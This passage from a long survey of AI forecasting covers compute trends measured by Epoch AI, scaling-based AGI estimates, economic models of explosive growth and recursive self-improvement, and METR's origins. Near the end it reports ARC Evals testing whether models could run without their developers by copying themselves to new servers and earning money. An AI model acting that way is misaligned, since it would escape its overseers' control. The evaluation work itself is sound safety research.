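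Another suspicion is that Cotra chose the date first and fitted her inputs to it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable. He was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. Alexander answered that she had only one proper study of algorithms to work from, which left her little room to adjust that input. But the commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore had room to adjust other inputs, but that doesn't show that she did so to reach a respectable date, and it is hard to see what evidence could. Cotra herself worried about pressure in both directions. She thought she might be protecting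 her reputation by changing her mind too slowly, but most of her friends expected AI soon and kept telling her that her timelines were too long.

Some readers think she shouldn't have published a date at all. One had worked on a 2015 forecast of the market for carbon fibre in cars and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He persuaded his bosses to publish that finding and a flowchart of possible outcomes instead of a number. Open Philanthropy couldn't avoid the question so easily, because it had to divide its money between AI and other causes whether or not anyone wrote down a probability.

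The report was easy to examine part by part, which Muehlhauser had found true of almost no forecast in 2015. Critics could say exactly which input they rejected and calculate a new date. An admiring review posted under the *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that everyone should derive their timelines from a version of Cotra's model with their own numbers in it. Daniel Kokotajlo kept her framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the computation that AGI would need.

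## Epoch AI and the measurement of inputs

John Crox could check Cotra's growth rates in 2025 because Epoch AI had spent years measuring the actual rates. The organisation tracks the inputs to AI systems, especially the computation developers use to train them, but also chips, money, data and better algorithms.

### From a spreadsheet to an institute

Jaime Sevilla was doing a PhD in artificial intelligence when he was surprised to find that hardly anyone had studied the field's trends systematically. He described this in a 2024 podcast interview, Daniel Filan's *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. He and Pablo Villalobos went through about a hundred important machine-learning papers and recorded each model's size and the computation used to train it. By 2021 a group of volunteers was doing this work, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*.

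The volunteers published their analysis of training compute in February 2022. *The Economist*, the OECD and Our World in Data featured it, and in April the group founded Epoch AI. Epoch AI named seven founders in its announcement: Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy was an adviser. Besiroglu had led strategy for Metaculus and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. He later left Epoch AI with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

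Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI its first large grant, of $1.96 million, in June 2022 (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*, 2022). Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* counts 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in effective altruism, was the new institute's "fiscal sponsor", which means that it received the money on Epoch AI's behalf. It also helped to run the institute. Epoch AI is now an independent non-profit, but it still relies heavily on Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI lists about $48 million in grants from this funder, nearly half of which came in October 2026.

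### OpenAI's fifteen systems

Sevilla knew of one serious earlier attempt, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They wrote that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that compute is by far the easiest of these to measure. They looked at the compute used to train a single model, because they expected this to track the power of the best models more closely than chip speed or data centre size would.

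Using data on 15 systems, Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

Doubling times can make very different rates look similar. If something doubles every *d* months, it grows each year by a factor of

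*2^(12/d)*

A quantity that doubles every 6 months grows 4-fold in a year and 64-fold in three years, while one that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold in a year and about 1,500-fold in three years.

OpenAI warned that no one could tell from the trend how long it would last, but thought that betting against it in the short term would be a mistake. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. Two guest posts on AI Impacts' blog disagreed with this kind of reading. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that the data could just as easily be a reason to expect very capable AI later. If it took 300,000 times more computation to get from recognising photographs to mastering the game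 of Go, the next few advances might also need far more computation.

### Estimating what developers don't report

Most papers don't report how much computation a model took, so researchers have to work it out. OpenAI used two methods and demonstrated both on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model.

One method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's developers wrote that training took five to six days on two graphics chips. Each chip could perform at most 1.58 trillion operations per second, and OpenAI assumed that it managed about a third of that in practice. Five and a half days is about 475,000 seconds, so the total is

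*2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP*

The other method counts the arithmetic. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion steps to process one image, and each step is a multiplication and an addition, which makes two operations. Learning from an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it. The program went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which gives

*0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP*

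The answers don't always agree this well. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. The Epoch AI founders adopted the same methods in 2022 and expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two.

Since then the leading companies have become much more secretive. Google did not publish the details of its Gemini Ultra model, so Epoch AI's researchers guessed how many chips Google had and how long the training run had lasted. They also compared Gemini Ultra's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute they knew, to estimate how much compute such scores would normally take. The two approaches gave similar answers, and the researchers settled on an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sevilla told Filan that this could be wrong by a factor of five. For some models the researchers also have to use leaks and rumours.

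An estimate based on test scores also cannot serve as evidence that more compute leads to higher scores, because it already relies on that assumption.

The figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, usually because nobody outside the company knows when training began. Sevilla thought the models companies were testing internally might be two to four times larger than the public ones.

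### Three eras

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results, improve on earlier systems and be notable, for example by having more than a thousand citations. Systems from 2020 onwards had had little time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgment for those. They fitted a line to the logarithm of compute in each period.

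| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 times | 80 times |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 times | 12 times |

Compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law until around 2010, when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off. Large-scale models began with AlphaGo, the Go program Google DeepMind built in 2015, and used about a hundred times more compute than ordinary systems of the time. Big companies had started to spend far more on a single project than researchers had before.

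The large-scale trend is the weakest of these results. The researchers picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their selection. Other reasonable cut-offs changed the doubling time by less than two months, but the group was small with any of them. The researchers said they weren't confident it was a separate category.

### Why the two studies differed

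OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, while Sevilla and colleagues found 5.7 months for deep learning. The estimates differed mostly because they covered different years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years that OpenAI had covered, they got 3.7 months.

So the difference comes mostly from what happened after 2017 and from a few very large systems. OpenAI had fitted one trend line to both ordinary models and DeepMind's enormous game-playing projects, which came at the end of the period and made the line steeper. One rough outside estimate puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, at $35 million. A similarly rough estimate for GPT-3, from 2020, is about $4.6 million.

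GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. At OpenAI's rate, the largest training run would have grown about 550-fold in that time. The researcher Alex Lyzhov concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Anyone building a timeline that year could have found published doubling times from 3.4 months to over two years.

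Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain all this with two trends, ordinary and large-scale, but acknowledged that a single trend that slowed down would also fit. In the single-trend account, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards. The doubling time for the whole period was 5.7 months, slower than for either part, because the fitted line drops about twentyfold where the parts meet, from 10²¹ FLOP to 5 × 10¹⁹. The line drops because the list has far more models per year after 2017, most of them ordinary ones, not because developers cut back. A doubling time therefore depends partly on which models are listed, which is a good reason to publish the list, as Epoch AI does.

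### Did the trend last?

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It found that the compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, close to the earlier result. Epoch also replaced the large-scale category with a simpler one, the ten largest models at any given time. Compute growth among these frontier models had slowed in about 2018, to a factor of 4.2 a year. That figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including them lowers recent growth to a factor of 3.3 a year.

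They then tried to predict the training compute of the largest models of 2023 from that of GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4 times a year gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, and 5 times a year gives 8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵, lies between them. However, the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose those rates, which makes the match less impressive. Using only data from before GPT-3, they would have had rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year. Those rates imply between about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifteenfold range that does include the Gemini Ultra estimate.

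Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year.

Sevilla says the smoothness of this trend keeps him awake at night. Better hardware explains only a small part of the growth, and most of the rest comes from higher spending. He told Filan that companies may increase spending in steps to learn how to manage larger runs before risking more on them. They also have a reason to wait, because the same money will buy more chips and better algorithms next year. These explanations are guesses, and forecasters who don't know why the trend has been so steady can't be sure when it will change.

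Growth in training compute may soon slow. According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. But a run of more than about nine months probably isn't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. On current trends, developers will reach that limit in about 2027. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times (5 / 1.4). Developers could make up the difference with more chips, if they can get and afford them. Training costs are already growing 3.5 times a year, so Carey's old worry about affordability still applies.

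Improvements in algorithms are much harder to measure than growth in compute. Few people train models with old and new algorithms to the same performance and compare the compute used, so Epoch AI's researchers collected results from many language models and tried 14 equations relating performance to model size, data and year. The equation they chose implies that the compute needed for a given performance falls to about a third each year. This estimate is very uncertain, with halving times ranging from about 5 to 14 months. The method also assumes that a new technique helps small and large models equally, a problem Sevilla called "the bane of my existence" because some techniques probably help only at large scale.

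He gave one example that fits the estimate fairly well. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent of GPT-2, a 2019 model, for about $700, and guessed that the original had cost about $100,000. This implies that the cost fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. But chips became about 35% more cost-effective each year, so better methods account for only about a twofold annual gain, at least for this small model.

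### Why count compute instead of forecasting AGI?

Anyone can check a compute trend after a few years, while many AGI forecasts take decades to check. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time failed within three years, which was useful because it showed that a few unusual projects had distorted the trend. Compute also seems easier to predict. Filan noticed that a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021 put the largest model of 2024 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra.

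People who disagree about AGI can still use the same figures. A government that wants to regulate only the largest models needs to know how large those are. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, put extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sevilla didn't know how officials had chosen that number, but he strongly suspected that they had looked at Epoch AI's data and picked a level that no model had reached but some soon would.

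Forecasters who want to predict when transformative AI will arrive need growth rates for their models, whether or not they accept Cotra's biological anchors. Supplying those rates was part of Epoch AI's original plan. In its 2022 announcement, Epoch AI promised to clarify "when and how" transformative AI would arrive, through trend research and forecasting models. The research would provide numbers for the models, which would in turn show which trends were worth measuring.

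Today Epoch AI calls itself a "data-first research nonprofit" and promises not to favour any agenda. Its stated mission no longer mentions transformative AI. Its director had already moved in this direction in *What is Epoch?* (2025), where he described the mission as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. The newer wording is easier to defend to people outside effective altruism, including the companies and governments that now pay Epoch AI for research and advice.

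Epoch AI built GATE, an economic model of AI automation, and Jaime Sevilla's staff page there lists a forecast of AI progress to 2040 that he wrote with Yafah Edelman. Epoch AI also maintains a public database, *Data on AI Models*, and tracks chip sales and data centres. These data are now useful to many people who don't read forecasts of transformative AI.

Neutral data can still have effects that its publishers don't want. Filan, whose podcast is about catastrophic risk from AI, asked Sevilla whether Epoch AI's research might help companies build AI faster. Sevilla agreed that it might to some extent, but thought the companies already knew most of it. He was also unsure whether AI ought to go faster or slower, and said his view changed from day to day. His claim that companies already knew most of the research is plausible for compute figures, since a company knows how much compute it used,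 but less plausible for research on which methods scale best, which could be new to a smaller company.

### From compute to ability

One can forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁸ FLOP without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. When Filan asked about AGI, Sevilla reasoned that 10²⁶ FLOP was probably too little and 10⁴⁰ probably too much. At today's growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compute would take 20 years to cross the 14 orders of magnitude between those limits, and longer if growth slows. Most of that uncertainty would remain even with perfect data on compute.

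Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu tried to reduce it in 2023 with a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It doesn't use the brain at all. It starts with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The measure of performance is the loss, *L*, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A common form is

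*L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ*

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because human writing is never entirely predictable.

The difference *L − E* therefore measures how far the model's writing is from human writing. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. On average each token shifts the logarithm of the odds by about *L − E*. To become 20 to 1 sure, the judge needs roughly

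*ln 20 / (L − E)*

tokens. To use invented numbers, a difference of 0.01 means about 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. A difference of 0.001 means about 3,000, the length of an essay.

Barnett and Besiroglu argued that a model whose writing passes for human over the length of a scientific paper should be able to do the intellectual work of writing one. A forecaster can then choose a length, calculate the loss it requires, use the scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that loss, and use the trend in compute to estimate when that much will be available. Real people are worse than an ideal judge at telling a model's writing from a human's, so the method also allows for a lower compute requirement.

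This replaces a guess about brains with something researchers can measure, but it needs strong assumptions. The scaling law has to hold for models far larger than any in the experiments, and researchers have to decide how long a text is long enough. Learning to predict the text of scientific papers also doesn't teach a model to carry out the laboratory experiments they report. The method can err in the other direction too, because an AI could do excellent research even if a careful reader could tell its writing from a person's. The answer therefore makes more sense as an upper limit on the compute required than as a best guess, much as Karnofsky said of the biological anchors.

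Scaling laws also depend on the training method, which changes over time. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, while Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points a year. Yet it describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate, so a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed the change.

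Filan asked Sevilla in 2024 how a given loss translates into what an AI can do, and mentioned the Direct Approach. Sevilla replied that he didn't have a good answer. A colleague, David Owen, had reviewed attempts to predict which jobs AI would automate first and found that they all disagreed with one another. Epoch AI had recently started testing models itself, which led to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

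## Economic models of AI automation

A forecast of AI's capabilities doesn't show how much work AI will do, or how soon. Once people were using ChatGPT and its rivals in their jobs, forecasters at Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI began forecasting this too. They drew on growth economics, which studies how workers, machines and new ideas combine to raise output.

A few people had modelled the economic effects of AI automation before 2023. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson calculated that machines able to do most jobs could raise economic growth from about 4% a year to something like 40%. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Models from 2023 onward also included compute and algorithms, so forecasters could use the trends that Epoch AI was measuring.

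### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra had estimated when a transformative model would arrive. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, used a similar framework to ask whether human-level AI would come suddenly or follow years of AI that was nearly as capable. He measured the "takeoff" from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander described this as gradual and continuous but fast and terrifying, like skiing down Mount Everest.

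Stripped to its core, the calculation is

*years of takeoff = G / g*

where *G* is the number of orders of magnitude between the effective compute needed for 20% of jobs and for all of them, and *g* is the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year. At the recent growth rate of 10.7 times a year, *g* is about 1, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about four years and a gap of ten takes about ten.

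However, *g* rises during the takeoff, because AI does a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms. In an invented example, if the gap is 4 and *g* doubles from 1 to 2 halfway through, the first half takes two years and the second takes one. The length of the takeoff depends directly on the gap, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI, which wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran the simulations, lets readers try their own values in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

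### The case for explosive growth

Davidson's three-year estimate is about what AI *can* do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked how such AI would affect world output in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review written at Epoch AI. They kept the 30% threshold for explosive growth but measured growth from the highest previous level of output, so a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

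Their main argument is that AI would turn labour into something people can buy more of. Today a country can reinvest its output in factories but can't use it to produce more adult workers at short notice. If AI can replace workers, investment can increase every important input at once. In symbols,

*Y = A × K^β*

where *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines and AI workers, *A* is productivity, and β measures how strongly output responds to *K*. Productivity also rises with spending on research, but ideas get harder to find. If doubling research spending eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r, growth accelerates whenever

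*β + r > 1*

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues put *r* at about 0.32 for the US economy. If β is 1, so that a second set of identical factories and workers doubles output, doubling everything multiplies output by 2 × 2^0.32, or about 2.5. People can reinvest the extra output, so the next doubling comes sooner. Growth would still accelerate with β as low as 0.69.

The same theory offers a simple explanation for why economic growth sped up for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas. On this account, the acceleration stopped when richer families began having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that other explanations, such as better institutions, deserve some weight, and that economists disagree about the data for the distant past.

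They also have an argument that doesn't need any new ideas. With technology fixed, they calculated that growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

*$150,000 × s^(10/7)*

where *s* is the share of output that society invests. They estimated the cost at $15,000, from the price of chips and a guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Society would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produces. Chips get cheaper, so this matters less if capable AI is 10 or 20 years away. Robots are another problem. An industrial robot cost about $100,000, and adding one to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the required investment to over 80% of output, unless mass production made robots much cheaper.

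### When people still do a tenth of the work

Explosive growth might not require AI to do everything. Economists describe how tasks combine with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, a neglected task holds back all the others, just as a restaurant with a thousand cooks and one waiter doesn't serve many meals. With equally weighted tasks,

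*Y = (average of Iᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

and *Iᵢ* is the input to task *i*, from people or machines. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y = 1 / (average of 1/Iᵢ)*

Suppose every task starts with an input of 1, so output is also 1. AI then takes over 90% of the tasks and supplies unlimited input to them. For those tasks 1/*Iᵢ* falls to zero, and only the remaining tenth counts. If workers stay in their tasks,

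*Y = 1 / (0.1 × 1/1) = 10*

If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks has ten times as much labour, and

*Y = 1 / (0.1 × 1/10) = 100*

So output rises at most tenfold in one case and a hundredfold in the other. Whether either rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. To average at least 30% a year, the tenfold rise would have to happen in less than nine years and the hundredfold rise in less than 18.

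The results are also very sensitive to σ. With 90% of tasks automated, output rises by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 35 | 350 |
| 0.71 | 320 | 3,200 |

Erdil and Besiroglu took their plausible range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour. Substitution between tasks may be quite different. They also admitted that they had no good information about how many tasks people would still do.

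Even in Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, with σ at one third and a quarter of tasks left to people, output rises eightfold. But this assumes that workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they don't, output only doubles, which over ten years is growth of 7% a year. Both results also assume unlimited machine input, which is generous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the US labour force.

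### GATE

In the bottleneck example AI simply arrives. Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) also covers how society pays for it. People invest in chips and research, which increases effective compute. More compute automates more tasks, so output rises, and people reinvest some of it in compute. The stock of effective compute, *C*, changes each year by

*growth rate of S × C − δ × C + I × H × S*

where *I* is spending on new computing hardware, *H* is the operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, *S* is the efficiency of algorithms, and δ is the share of hardware that wears out each year. Better algorithms improve every existing chip, whereas better hardware only helps with new purchases.

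GATE then uses Davidson's idea of a gap to turn compute into automation. If *f₀* is the share of tasks already automated, the share AI can do is

*f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C_T / C₀) / log(T / C₀)*

Here *C_T* is the compute used to train the largest model, *C₀* is the level at which further automation begins, and *T* is the level at which AI can do every task. Each tenfold increase in compute between *C₀* and *T* automates the same share of tasks. If the two levels were ten orders of magnitude apart and nothing was automated at the start, each tenfold increase would automate another 10% of tasks. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the model, but only up to a point.

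An imaginary planner sets society's level of investment to maximise consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how much compute automation will take. The user chooses whether displaced workers move freely to other tasks, which is the default, or leave the workforce for good.

With its default settings, GATE predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. The figure shocked the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the result "far too aggressive" and says such growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.61, but the model usually still predicts rapid growth when σ is much lower, which means much tighter bottlenecks.

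The figure is high partly because the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains. Real investors don't know whether full automation is possible or what it would cost, so Epoch AI built an optional version in which the planner is uncertain and learns from results. Even in this version, society could invest over a fifth of its output and growth could still be explosive, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*.

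The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace any worker, although many jobs would need robots. But it leaves out progress in technologies unrelated to AI, which would make growth even faster. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that the model omitted regulatory, legal and social friction, and with it the questions that matter most if AI doesn't take off.

GATE is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a growth rate, since its makers reject its main prediction. Even comparisons require care. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the model has over forty parameters, and its optional parts can make the simulation especially unstable. Epoch AI says it still needs to calibrate the model with real-world data.

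In April 2025, the month after GATE came out, Besiroglu announced Mechanize, which he founded with Erdil and their colleague Matthew Barnett. The company makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI, and aims to automate the whole economy. One critic on X, quoted by Fortune, saw this as near-confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been feeding into work on more capable AI. An Epoch AI director remarked sarcastically that it was just what they had wanted for their birthday, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025). Besiroglu and Erdil had argued that automation could cause explosive growth, and their company was now trying to bring it about. This didn't make their published models wrong, and anyone can check them.

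### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people about the future of the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

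The researchers also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the experts predicted economic growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They expected larger changes in employment and wealth. The share of adults in the labour force would fall to 55%, which means about 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth would own 80% of all wealth, the most since 1939.

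These forecasts don't directly contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, who assumed that AI could do nearly everything. Partial automation has a much smaller effect. In the example with σ at 0.5, automating half of all tasks only doubles output if workers stay in their old tasks, and quadruples it if they move to the tasks that aren't automated. Spread over twenty years, that would still add 3.5 or 7 percentage points to annual growth, while the experts expected AI to add about one. The experts must therefore also doubt that firms will adopt AI quickly, that machine input will be anywhere near unlimited, or that the formula is right.

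### Slow adoption, scarce land and the law

Current evidence favours the economists. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Erdil and Besiroglu reasonably reply that their models predict a slow start when tasks depend on one another. Suppose σ is 0.5, workers move freely, and AI takes over 1% of all tasks each year. Output quadruples in the first 50 years, growing less than 3% a year. It also quadruples in the five years when automation rises from 90% to 95% of tasks, growing 32% a year. The last tasks matter most because they limit total output. The executives' answers are therefore only weak evidence against explosive growth. For the same reason, the theory is hard to test until most work has been automated.

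Growth must run into physical limits eventually, but perhaps not soon. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could use about a thousand times more energy before matching the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. The speed of construction is a more immediate limit. China grew by about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and its growth peaked at about 15%. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI could help to build things faster, which is plausible but is also part of what they are trying to show.

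They doubt that governments would hold AI back for decades, because the gains would be so large and countries would compete. From the 1780s Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain repealed the rules by the 1840s. This is a reasonable argument against a lasting worldwide ban, but many smaller rules could have a similar effect. If hospitals, courts and other institutions had to keep people in a quarter of all tasks, output in the example could rise at most fourfold if workers stayed in their current tasks, or sixteenfold if they all moved into the protected ones. Local opposition can also slow the supply of compute, and it led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

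Customers may also insist on human service. Computers play better chess than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that customers have this kind of preference for 5–10% of tasks. Their formula suggests that this share is too small to prevent explosive growth.

They considered nine objections and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The chance that at least one of them would prevent it could still be considerable, although several would probably be right or wrong together. For example, AI that was very good at solving problems could get around many bottlenecks at once. Overall, they thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all work, and called estimates below 20% unreasonably low. That last claim seems too strong, because it rests on guessed elasticities and on models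 applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

A narrower feedback loop could matter long before AI does most of the work in the economy. AI already helps to write the software for new AI systems, and the results could make the next systems better at helping. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name Davidson's model as one of the foundations of work on this question. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition is

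*r × e × k > 1*

where *r* is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and *k* measures how much better algorithms raise that index.

They estimate *r* at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. They put *k* at 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

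The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, so each round is smaller than the last.

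Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain spread over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. In one comparison, a 2026 Claude model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

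The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, *r* is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their figure of 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't resolve the uncertainty, since more chips and staff could also have caused that progress.

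Even a loop that passed the threshold might soon be slowed by a shortage of computing power. OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If human researchers already have to wait for chips to test their ideas, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting too. AI might also improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. In that case, AI research could accelerate while GDP growth stayed close to what the economists expect.

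In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two authors call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The hardest number to estimate is *e*, the extra research that a more capable model makes possible. One way to estimate it would be to combine the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI with data on how model quality trades off against the number of copies running. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that budget share from any company.

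## METR, FrontierMath and the measurement of capabilities

Forecasters take most of their measurements of what AI models can do now from METR and Epoch AI. Data on compute show only how much developers put into a model, and economic models show only what might follow if AI could do people's jobs. METR started by checking AI systems for dangerous abilities and later turned to forecasting. Epoch AI was already forecasting when it began building its own tests. Cotra has made a similar move, from writing the biological anchors report to working at METR.

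### From danger tests to time horizons

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center led by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI. The team tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic to find out whether a model could keep running without its developers, for example by copying itself to a new server and earning money to pay for it. It found that GPT-4 could not. In 2023 the team became independent and took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for assessing companies' models, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their systems.

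When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the result does not show how close the model came to passing or when a later one might pass. METR needed a scale for measuring progress, and in March 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues proposed one, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

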